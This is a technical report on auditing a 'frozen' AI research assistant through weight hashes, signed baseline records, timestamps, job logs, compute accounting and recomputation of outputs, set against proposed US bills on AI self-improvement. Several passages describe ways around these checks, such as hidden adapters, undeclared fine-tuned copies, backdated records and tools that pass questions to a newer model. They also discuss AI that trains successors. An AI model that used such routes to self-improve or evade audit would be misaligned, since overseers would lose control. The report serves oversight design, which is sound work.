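# Verifying that an AI research assistant stayed frozen: weight hashes, job logs and compute accounting

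## What an auditor would have to confirm, and why

A frozen AI research assistant is an AI model that helps people do research without being changed itself. The idea comes up in debates about laws and treaties that would stop AI systems from building better AI systems. A blanket ban would also deprive researchers of a tool they could use to study AI safety, so one suggestion is to let a single fixed model keep reading papers, writing code and analysing experiments, as long as nobody improves it and it never tries to build a successor. The operator (the company or laboratory running the model) would have to show that it had kept to those terms, and an outside auditor would have to check.

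What an auditor has to check depends on how a model works. A language model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the program on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from a finished model. Inference is running the model to get answers, and it reads the weights without changing them, however many questions the model is given.

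"Frozen" therefore means that the assistant may still run inference, but no one may train it further. Over an audited period, say three months, the operator's promise consists of two claims.

- The freeze claim: the assistant's weights, and any other parts that the operator undertook to keep fixed, did not change.
- The no-training claim: no training job ran that the assistant had started, either directly or through a process that it had started.

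An auditor would have to confirm both that the assistant's weights stayed fixed and that it launched no training jobs. An assistant with fixed weights could still launch a job that trains a different and better model. Its human developers could also be giving it new weights every night, even if it launches no jobs itself.

The no-training claim can also hold when the operator's machines did some training. Safety researchers often train small models as test subjects, and a law might well allow this. The auditor then has to establish who or what started each job, which is harder than establishing that a job exists. Both claims also hold if the assistant writes a training program and an engineer starts it, even though an AI has then helped to improve AI. Whether that counts as a violation depends on what the law is meant to prevent.

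### What the bills and the draft treaty say

The most prominent American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced later that month. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's definition covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. It would also impose a pause on "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced systems only under a charter from the department.

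The sponsors seem to have added AI that develops AI to their public case late. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's first announcement, did not mention it. By the time they introduced the bill, Casar was promising to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in a press release that the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. He also told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams explained the term in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

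The bill apparently does this by listing precursor capabilities, which it treats as steps towards superintelligence. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a second-hand account from a Spanish technology site, the list includes substantially accelerating AI research and self-improvement without human help. Similarly, Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence.

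For a frozen assistant, the terms of the pause matter more than the permanent ban. The Standard says that during the pause no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Teknófilo also reports an exception for changes that remove precursor capabilities or disable the system. On that reading, the pause would in effect create a legal duty to keep every advanced model already on the market frozen, though a laboratory could presumably keep using one for safety research.

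An assistant's ability to speed up AI research substantially might itself count as a precursor capability. Teknófilo reports that the bill provides for cutting models with such capabilities off from the internet, and for disabling them within 30 days if no one verifies that the capability is gone. Because of the exception for removing capabilities, some changes to a paused model would be lawful. An auditor would have to confirm that the model changed only in permitted ways, which requires a record of its state before and after each change.

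Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act addresses self-improvement more directly. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. This description comes from *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relies on CNBC's report of a summary. Independent auditors would be stationed in every frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models) and report to the agency. Employees who disable logging would face criminal penalties. That provision is closely relevant to the no-training claim because logs are the natural place to look for a forbidden training job.

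An audit needs a precise definition of what is banned, and Khanna's explanation of his target leaves some room for argument. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he called it "AI that can train itself" and said that the capability does not exist yet. The Sanders–Casar press release says that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Both can be true if Khanna means the complete loop with no people in it and the press release means parts of the loop. Under Khanna's narrower description, a job that the assistant proposed and a person approved might fall outside the ban. The no-training claim, as defined above, would count that job if the assistant started it after the approval.

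A third American bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure the activity without forbidding it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review. These figures would help address the gap noted earlier, where an AI does the work and a person gives the go-ahead.

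The international proposal closest to allowing an exception is the draft treaty published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It exempts training runs below 10²² operations from oversight and allows exceptions by a two-thirds vote. A frozen assistant for safety research would be an obvious candidate for such a vote, but the parties would still have to agree on what "frozen" means and how to check it.

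None of the bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, contains a clause written for a frozen research assistant. That exception is only an idea under discussion, and the bills themselves are some way from becoming law. The Standard reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, was introduced on 23 September and is now with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and that the House version, H.R. 10538, was introduced on 24 September and is now with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Tom's Guide also reports that the proposal is still in committee, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The proposal is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage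 superintelligence. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Khanna had announced his bill but not introduced it when Stan wrote about it on 29 September.

### What the auditor has to work with

There appears to be no established procedure for auditing a frozen assistant. The available methods come from related work on verifying AI agreements, proving which model produced an output, and accounting for computation.

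A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same value, and changing any bit of the file gives a different one. An auditor can therefore compare two versions of a file hundreds of gigabytes in size by comparing two strings of a few dozen characters. If the operator publishes the hash of the weights on the first day of the audited period, it commits itself to one particular set of weights without showing them to anybody. Keeping them secret matters commercially because the weights are the most valuable thing many AI companies own.

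The evidence for the no-training claim is in the job records of the cluster, a group of machines linked so that they can work on one problem. Large models run on clusters, and each machine usually holds several AI chips (GPUs). Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to the machines and records who ran what, where and for how long. This use is usually counted in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Sanders–Casar threshold also counts operations on whole numbers.

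A well-used Nvidia H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At that rate, reaching the draft treaty's threshold of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 chips running for seven hours. Reaching the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips running for roughly 29 days.

Now compare a small update to an assistant. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP per weight for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with 100 billion weights and a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens:

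6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about four GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the treaty's lower limit, so a limit on run size alone would not catch it. The Sanders–Casar pause, as reported, instead applies its threshold to the training that produced the model. Once a model is over that threshold, any fine-tuning is a breach, however small. This is hard to audit, because the forbidden fine-tuning may take only half an hour on one eight-chip server in a cluster of thousands.

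### Why it is hard to prove that nothing happened

Both claims are negative, so an auditor has to confirm that something did not happen at any time or in any place within the audit's scope. A positive claim is usually easier to confirm because one well-documented instance is enough. For example, an operator can show that it ran a certain safety test by producing the job record, the code and the results, and the auditor can run the test again.

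No single exhibit can prove that something never happened. The freeze claim is that, for every copy of the assistant and at every moment in the period, the hash of the weights in use equals the hash in the original record. The no-training claim is that, for every job that ran, either the job was not training or the assistant did not start it. One counterexample refutes either claim. Favourable examples prove a claim only if they cover every case, and the auditor needs some independent reason to believe that they do.

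Matching hashes on the first and last day show only that the weight file was the same on those two days. They don't show whether other weights were used in the weeks between, or whether there was a second copy of the model on another machine.

Random spot checks help, but they can easily miss a short violation. If a modified model did the assistant's work for 7 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, an auditor who checks a random tenth of the month (72 hours) will miss all 7 with a probability of roughly 0.9⁷, or 48%. The auditor would need to check about 250 hours to bring that below 5%. A longer violation is much easier to catch. If the modified model ran for 70 hours, the same 72 checks would miss it less than once in a thousand audits.

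Even this calculation assumes that the auditor can sample from every hour and every machine. If the operator supplies the list of machines, the auditor will never select a machine missing from it, however many samples they draw. Similarly, an auditor who reads every entry in a scheduler's log has checked only the jobs that were logged.

The operator can get around the difficulty by replacing each negative claim with a positive one that accounts for a total. For the freeze claim, the operator shows which weights produced the assistant's outputs throughout the period, leaving no time when other weights could have been used. For the no-training claim, it shows what the cluster's chips were doing throughout the period, leaving no spare capacity for an undeclared job. This is called compute accounting. Both claims depend on the total being correct, and the auditor's confidence in the total depends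 on who supplied it.

### Three levels of distrust

How much an auditor can take on trust varies widely, and a check that is sufficient in one setting can be nearly worthless in another. Three cases cover most of the range.

The mildest case is an honest operator who may make mistakes. An engineer might load the wrong saved version of the weights, or an automatic process might install an improved model overnight because no one turned it off. The assistant might also call a software tool that, among other things, fine-tunes a small model, which nobody had thought of as training. The work resembles a safety inspection. The operator wants the errors found, so the auditor can generally believe its logs and let its staff compute the hashes.

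The next case is a company with a motive to slant its reports, because it has competitors and a somewhat better assistant is worth money. It probably won't forge everything, since too many employees would have to know, but it may describe a doubtful job in the most favourable terms or leave an inconvenient machine out of the inventory. The auditor needs records that the company's managers could not have altered by themselves, and access to people who might contradict the official account. Parts of the American bills seem designed for such a company. Khanna's resident auditors are one example, and Teknófilo reports that the Sanders–Casar bill protects employees from retaliation if they report violations.

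Heavy penalties may also encourage concealment. The Sanders–Casar bill carries up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations, and a company could lose its authorisation and the assets connected with the breach. An operator that finds an innocent mistake in its own logs would then have a strong reason to keep quiet about it, so an operator that was honest when an audit began could become dishonest during it. How a law treats prompt confession is likely to affect how far the auditor can rely on the logs.

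The hardest case is a state willing to cheat at great expense. It can order its staff to lie, keep whole facilities secret, and tamper with chips or measuring equipment before an inspector arrives. Khanna has called for a treaty between the United States and China that is "both enforceable and verifiable", and a treaty between such rivals has to allow for the possibility that either side will cheat in these ways. The operator's own records are then weak evidence unless something outside its control confirms them, such as the number of chips in a building, the electricity the building draws, or readings from equipment the inspectors brought.

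The same evidence proves different amounts in the three cases. Suppose the hash of the assistant's weights matches the recorded one at every check. If the operator is honest, the match nearly settles the claim that the assistant stayed frozen on the machines checked. If the operator is a company with something to gain, the match is meaningful evidence if someone independent computed the hash on the machine that was serving the assistant. If the operator is a hostile state, the match shows that a file with the right contents exists, and the auditor still has to find out whether the assistant is running from that file.

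## Recording the frozen state and hashing the weight files

Before anyone computes a hash, the operator and the auditor have to agree on which parts of the assistant must not change. They write these down in a baseline record, a dated list of files and settings with a hash for each. The audit can enforce only what is on the list, so the operator can change any part that was left off without breaking its promise.

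The record needs to cover more than the weight file, because changes to most of a deployed assistant's many other parts can alter its behaviour while the weight file stays identical. There seems to be no standard list of these parts for a frozen assistant. The nearest precedent is in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), which describes a design for public agencies that want to use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes when it adopts its scoring policy and enters the list in a public log. The list covers the model, the software that runs it, the scoring criteria and the template for the model's instructions, so the agency cannot secretly change any of them later. A research assistant needs a longer list because it also uses tools and keeps notes.

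### What to freeze, log or leave free

For each part, the operator can promise to keep it fixed, promise to log every change, or promise nothing. A sensible rule is to freeze whatever training produced, along with anything that could have the same effect as training, and to log what people or the assistant write in ordinary language. The everyday material of research needs no promise. The choices below are one way to apply this rule, and a law could divide the parts differently.

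The freeze claim is that the original weight file does not change. But operators of large models usually run a compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on fewer chips and answers faster. A weight of 0.3172 might become 0.32. This rounding changes some of the model's answers, and an operator with several types of chip may keep several copies, each rounded differently. The operator should therefore freeze every copy that serves the assistant and record a separate hash for each. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide to protecting model files, similarly recommends a new signature for each copy derived from a model, including compressed ones.

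Adapters are the easiest way to change a model without touching its weight file. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the inference program combines with the originals as it runs. In the most common kind, the program replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin grids whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, B is 10,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 10,000, then W holds 100 million weights and the adapter holds 320,000, or about 0.3% as many.

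Making an adapter is fine-tuning, but the adapter is a separate file, so the hash of the original file still matches. The record should therefore name the permitted adapters, or state that there are none, and forbid the inference program from loading any file that is not on the list. An auditor who checked only the listed files would miss an added adapter. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly suggests that sites that distribute models could reject an upload containing files missing from its signed list.

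The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. If someone reassigned the numbers, the model would receive different input for the same question. Nobody normally needs to change this small file after training, so freezing it causes almost no inconvenience.

The inference code reads the weights and does the arithmetic. It could also add a fixed set of numbers to the model's intermediate results, which can shift behaviour much as an edit to the weights would. An assistant could also become noticeably better at research if a change to the code's settings allows it to reason for ten times as long on each problem. These are good reasons to freeze the code and its settings, but operators have to fix bugs and security holes. A workable compromise is to allow fixes if the operator logs the reason and keeps both versions, so that the auditor can compare them on the same questions.

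The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the assistant reads before each task. It can make a cautious assistant bold, and a long prompt can include worked examples that teach the model a method without any training. Bicakci's design fixes the instruction template, which suits grant scoring because every applicant should be judged in the same way. Researchers need different instructions for different projects, so logging the prompt is probably better here than freezing it. The text is short, so the operator can keep every version in full, and can still record any safety rules in it as frozen.

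Tool definitions describe the programs that the assistant may call, such as a search engine or a code runner. A new tool can give an unchanged model new abilities, including the ability to submit jobs to the cluster, on which the no-training claim depends. A tool could also pass difficult questions to a newer model, which would then answer them in place of the frozen one. The operator should freeze the list of tools and record the program behind each definition and its permissions. Otherwise someone could widen a tool's access without changing its description.

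Stored memory is the notes an assistant keeps from earlier tasks and rereads later. Over three months it may collect many methods that work, and so improve at its job without any change to its weights. A strict law could require the operator to wipe the notes after each project. Under a looser law, it makes sense to log the notes rather than freeze them, because they are useful only if they can change. Some systems may store memory as trained numbers instead of text, and the record should treat those as adapters.

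A retrieval database is a collection of documents that the assistant can search, with relevant passages added to its input. There is a good case for letting the operator add published literature during the freeze. New documents change the assistant's answers, but so do new questions, and an assistant that could not read this year's papers would soon be of little use. Anything the assistant itself writes into the database works as memory, however, so the operator should log it. The search also often relies on a small separate model to find related passages, and the operator should freeze that model's weights too.

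A baseline record on these lines would have the following entries.

| Part | Treatment | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight file | Freeze | Its hash |
| Compressed copies | Freeze | The hash of each copy and the method of making it |
| Adapters | Freeze | The hash of each permitted adapter, or "none" |
| Tokenizer | Freeze | Its hash |
| Inference code and settings | Freeze, apart from logged repairs | The hash of the code, and the settings in full |
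| System prompt | Log, with any safety rules frozen | The full text on the first day |
| Tool definitions | Freeze | The hash of each definition and program, and its permissions |
| Stored memory | Log, or wipe after each project | A copy of the notes on the first day |
| Retrieval database | Leave published documents free and log the assistant's own entries | The hash of the search model |

### What a hash guarantees

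SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit value, normally written as 64 characters. In *AI Verification*, an early study of how inspectors could check military systems, Mittelsteadt (2021) explains that such a function is useful because it is fast to compute, nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and in practice no two files share a hash. Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors hash a system's code after examining it and keep the hash, so that they could detect later changes without holding any state secrets.

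An operator that wanted to cheat might look for two different files with the same hash, commit to one and later use the other. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts with the best general method. A machine making 10²¹ attempts per second would need about ten billion years. Finding a substitute that matches a file already fixed would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

These figures assume that SHA-256 has no serious flaw, and nobody has published one that would make such a substitution practical. But Mittelsteadt notes that older, officially backed hash functions turned out to have weaknesses. The record should name the function it uses, and for a freeze lasting many years it could include hashes from two unrelated functions.

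An auditor cannot tell from a hash mismatch how much the weights changed. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole model does.

A published hash can also give something away. Nobody can recover the weights from it, but anyone with a candidate file can hash that file and compare. A competitor could find out whether the operator is using a particular public model, and an outsider could guess at the wording of a short system prompt until one guess matched. To prevent this, the operator picks a random 256-bit number r, keeps it secret and publishes

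C = SHA-256(r ‖ h)

where h is the hash of the file and ‖ means joining one string to the other. C is the commitment. An outsider cannot test a guess about the file without knowing r, and there are too many possible values to try. The operator cannot switch files either, because it would have to find another pair of values that gives the same C. At the audit, the operator hands over r, and the auditor hashes the file, computes C and compares it with the published value. A commitment that nobody can open is worthless, so the auditor should receive r in a sealed copy on the first day. The operator then cannot claim later to have lost it.

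### Hashing a large file in pieces

If a single hash covers a huge file, the auditor needs the entire file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree, or tree of hashes, avoids this. The operator cuts the file into chunks of equal size and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. This root hash depends on every bit of the file and goes into the baseline record as h.

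If a file has eight chunks, the operator can show that chunk 3 belongs to it by supplying the chunk and three hashes: the hash of chunk 4, the combined hash of chunks 1 and 2, and the combined hash of chunks 5 to 8. The auditor hashes chunk 3, joins the result to the hash of chunk 4 and hashes again, then repeats this step with each of the other two hashes in turn. If the final result equals the recorded root, the auditor has confirmed that chunk 3 is genuine without seeing the other seven.

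The method works just as well for a very large model. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. A chunk of 4 MiB is 4,194,304 bytes, so the file has

10¹² ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 238,419 chunks.

The number of chunks is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144), so the tree has 18 levels above the chunk hashes. The proof for one chunk contains one 32-byte hash from each level, or 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. The complete tree is about 15 MB.

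Most current signing software does not use a tree. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free program from an open-source project for signing software, hashes whole files or sections of files and lists the results. For the 1 TB model, a plain list of chunk hashes would take up less than 8 MB, small enough to store easily. A tree is useful when the auditor can see only part of the model at a time, as on a server whose chips each hold a fraction of the weights.

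### Why the auditor should hash the whole file

One core of a recent server with built-in SHA-256 instructions can plausibly hash 1.5 GB per second, though the exact speed depends on the processor. At that rate, hashing a 1 TB file takes about 11 minutes. Because the chunks are independent, eight cores could finish in under a minute and a half if the storage could supply data that fast. With a drive that reads 5 GB per second, the job would take a little over three minutes. A server has to read the whole file anyway whenever it loads the model.

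The auditor might still be tempted to save time by checking a random sample of chunks. This works well against ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, which changes almost every chunk. It works badly against a small local edit. If an edit touches k of the N chunks and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of missing it is about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

An edit within one chunk can change more than four million weights, and a sample of 1,000 chunks will miss it 99.6% of the time. A larger edit might replace one grid of 10,000 by 40,000 weights, which fills about 96 chunks. Published editing methods can change what a model says about a particular fact by altering a single such grid. A sample of 1,000 chunks would still miss this larger edit 67% of the time, and the auditor would have to check about 7,300 chunks, or 3% of the file, to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A full hash takes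 a few minutes and catches both edits.

Hashing takes little compute, so the auditor can also repeat it often. Mittelsteadt imagined a device attached to the inspected system that would hash its code from time to time and broadcast the result to an observer. For an AI model, the natural time to check is just before the server loads the file into memory, when the Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a signature.

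### Signing and dating the record

The operator writes the baseline record and signs it to make itself answerable for it. A digital signature is a value that the operator computes from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record since it was signed.

A standard format for this already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a model with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the operator can sign the model without modifying it. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025, according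 to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports an experiment in which Google's model-sharing site Kaggle signed models automatically as their authors uploaded them.

These schemes mainly protect a customer from someone who tampers with a model after its developer has released it. In the audit of a frozen assistant, the developer itself may be the one who tampers. Its signature proves that it made a claim about its model, but not that the claim is true. The developer still cannot later deny having made the claim.

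A signature does not prove when a record was made. The operator could change the model in March, write a new record, date it 1 January and sign it with the same key as before. An independent timestamping service prevents this. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard protocol. The operator sends the service a hash of the document, and the service adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The service receives only the hash, so the weights stay secret. Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends stamping the signature instead of the original file, which proves that the operator had signed by that time.

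The clock that dates the record has to be outside the control of anyone with a motive to change the date. Sigstore runs a public log of signatures called Rekor. The first version took the time from its own clock and stored it outside the protected part of the log, so whoever ran Rekor could have changed a date undetected. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes the second version, which gets its timestamps from a separate service.

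Even with timestamps, the operator could stamp two records on the first day, one describing the current assistant and one describing a better model held in reserve, and later show the auditor whichever suited it. The auditor should therefore insist on receiving a single record on the first day, and can also ask the operator to enter it in a public append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed.

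Such logs also use Merkle trees. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a technical standard for logs of website certificates, explains that a log's operator can use the tree to prove that the latest version contains everything in an earlier one. If the operator cannot produce a proof for an entry it has already acknowledged, that is evidence of misconduct. A dishonest operator might also show different contents to different people. Google (2025) says that Sigstore's design rules this out for signed models, and Sigstore has announced that Rekor's second version will include "witnessing", in which outside parties confirm that the log has only grown.

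Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that a rogue insider could not release a model as their company's own without leaving an entry in the log. An auditor can watch the log for unexpected new models that the operator signs during the freeze, though the operator would presumably not sign a secret model there. Rekor closes its log each year and opens a new one, so the operator should store the proof of its entry with the baseline record.

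Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency under scrutiny maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer a regulator or an international body to hold it. For the same reason, the auditor should hold the record of the frozen state. The signed record, the timestamp and the random value r would be enough, and none of them reveals the weights.

### When an honest operator's hash stops matching

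A file's hash can change even when the assistant has not. For example, the operator might move to servers that need the same weights split into 200 files instead of 100, which would give every file a new hash. If such false alarms happen every few weeks, the auditor may start to accept explanations without checking them and could then miss a real change.

If the weights are unchanged and have only been split into files differently, the auditor can ignore the file boundaries and hash each grid of weights separately under its own name. Sigstore's documentation mentions this as a possible method, but its program so far supports only files and sections of files, so the auditor would need additional software.

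Recompression for a new type of chip is harder because the stored numbers change, so the auditor needs to be able to repeat the conversion. The operator logs all the settings and the hashes of the committed original, the conversion program and the new copy. The auditor runs the same program on the original with the same settings and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the new copy. If they match, the new copy is added to the baseline record as a permitted version.

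This works only if the program gives exactly the same output each time. Simple rounding does, but some compression methods use sample texts to decide how to round, so the operator has to keep those texts and any random starting values. Chips that add many numbers at once may also add them in a different order on each run, which can change the last digits. If exact repetition is impossible, the auditor can supervise one conversion and approve the resulting copy. Some methods also train the compressed copy to recover lost accuracy. This is fine-tuning, so these methods can't be used on a frozen assistant.

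The operator must also keep the committed original for the whole period, even if no server uses it any more. If it is lost, nobody can check later conversions against it. Retraining may not recreate it, because training twice with identical code and data can give different weights (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*).

### What a matching hash leaves open

If the auditor hashes the whole file, gets the recorded root, and confirms the signature and timestamp, then the file on that disk is the one the operator committed to. But Aguirre and Millet warn that a malicious provider could still have put a different model into production, where users cannot tell the difference. Signing does not rule this out. In a draft standard for tracking models from training to output, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover the outputs a model produces.

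The operator could also copy the weight file to another machine and fine-tune the copy with modest compute. The original would still pass every check, and the auditor could not hash the altered copy without first finding that machine.

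## Showing that the running model is the recorded one

A matching hash shows that a file on the operator's disk is the recorded one, but the auditor still has to establish that this file produced the answers the researchers received. There are three ways to do this. The auditor can rerun some of the work from the recorded weights and compare the results. The chips can sign a statement about the program and weights loaded on them. Or the operator can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that it came from the recorded weights.

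Researchers developed most of these methods for customers who rent a model and suspect the seller of substituting a cheaper one. In an audit of a frozen assistant, the more likely substitute is an improved version of the same model. The checks work the same way, but a lightly fine-tuned copy is harder to detect because it resembles the original far more closely than a cheaper model does. A method that tolerates small differences may therefore do worse here than in its published tests.

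### Why one model can give two different answers

Computers don't do exact arithmetic, so the recorded model often gives a different answer when it is rerun on an old question, even without tampering. The auditor therefore can't treat every changed answer as a sign of tampering.

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the inference program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the picks.

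Rounding is a less obvious cause. AI chips keep only a few digits of each number and round after adding, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip kept three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Many of the numbers inside a large model are sums of thousands of products, and the chip divides each sum among many small units that work at the same time. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software decides how to divide each sum partly based on the size of the batch. The assistant may therefore compute slightly different numbers for the same question at busy and quiet hours.

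These differences are tiny, but they can grow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can swap them, and a single changed token changes every later one. Rounding can also affect mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models, in another way. Their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one handles the token, and the results may differ considerably.

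### Repeating the computation exactly

A dishonest operator could blame any mismatch on rounding, which would make recomputation much less useful. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that this excuse should rarely work. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran several families of models on rented NVIDIA chips, using two common inference programs and prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the compression format, the division of the model among chips and the batch size stayed the same. Two chips of the same type from different rental companies also agreed exactly. Changing the text of the other requests in a batch never affected the results.

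Cankaya found one source of real randomness. Some programs let the chip's units add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The randomness affected only certain models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers. One of them, Qwen3 8B, gave varying results with one routine for unpacking the weights and identical results with another, so an operator can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing different software.

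Cankaya concludes that an auditor can reproduce outputs exactly if the operator avoids such routines and records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the servers use
- how the operator divided the model among several chips, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
- the versions of all the software, including any custom parts
- the number of requests in the batch at each step.

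The first four rarely change, and the baseline record already covers the weights and the software. The last is one whole number per step, which takes almost no resources to log. If a server processes some prompts while generating answers to others, the operator also has to log each request's length and whether the server was processing its prompt or generating its answer. Cankaya's list leaves out the sampling settings, so the operator has to add those and the seed.

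An audit based on these records could go as follows.

1. For each request, the operator logs the complete input, the output, the batch sizes and the seed. It also logs a hash of one late internal result, such as the numbers that the last layer computed for the last token.
2. At the end of each day, the operator publishes a commitment to that day's log, so that it cannot rewrite entries later.
3. The auditor picks entries at random.
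4. On a machine under its own control, the auditor loads the weights and checks their hash against the baseline record.
5. The auditor reruns the model on the logged text and compares the hash of the same internal result with the logged one. It also uses the seed to confirm that the model would have picked the logged tokens.

The hash in step 1 means the operator doesn't have to store every intermediate number, which would be infeasible. Cankaya points out that a late internal result depends on all the computation before it, so its hash serves as a fingerprint of that computation.

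The complete input includes whatever the assistant's tools returned. If a tool called a newer model, the recomputation would still succeed, so the auditor has to check the tools separately.

The auditor needs the weights for step 4, and the operator won't want them to leave the building. A reasonable compromise is a sealed machine that the auditor supplies and the operator houses. The machine may not need AI chips, because Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's chips on ordinary processors. For Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the program exactly reproduced the results that four types of chip gave for the feed-forward blocks, which make up about half of each layer. For the attention blocks, which make up the other half and are more complicated, it matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared, at a length of 4,000 tokens.

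So far the program imitates only NVIDIA chips running dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Cankaya read the code of one mixture-of-experts model and expects that supporting it would need no new kinds of arithmetic, but has not built that version. The program also does not cover the secret routines that NVIDIA's library sometimes uses on H100-generation chips for texts under about 250 tokens. In cases the program does not cover, the auditor can rerun the work on the same type of chip that the operator used.

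The computing cost is modest. Inference takes about two FLOP per active weight for each token, so for 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, recomputation takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Cankaya estimates that about three large server processors could do this in a day, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the chips' rounding. Either way, the computation is tiny compared with what a large inference service does.

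Exact recomputation suits the freeze claim because even a slight change to the weights should alter the internal result. The main exception is a change to weights that a request never used. One model that Solberg tested has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. If someone altered a single expert, a short request might not use it, but a varied sample of long requests probably would.

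Newer software can remove the effect of batch size on a model's outputs, and Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports little loss of speed from using it. With such software, the operator would have less to log but could also add undeclared work to a batch without changing the declared outputs. Cankaya therefore suggests that a regulator could require software whose outputs do depend on batch size.

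### Accepting a close match

Without complete records, the auditor has to accept results that nearly agree. The best-known method for this is *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). The server takes a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these fingerprints are similar when the activations are similar. The auditor reruns the request, takes a second fingerprint and accepts the answer if the two are close enough.

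In its published tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and it worked across different types of chip. It would be much easier for an operator to adopt than exact recomputation, because it does not require reproducing every detail of the original run.

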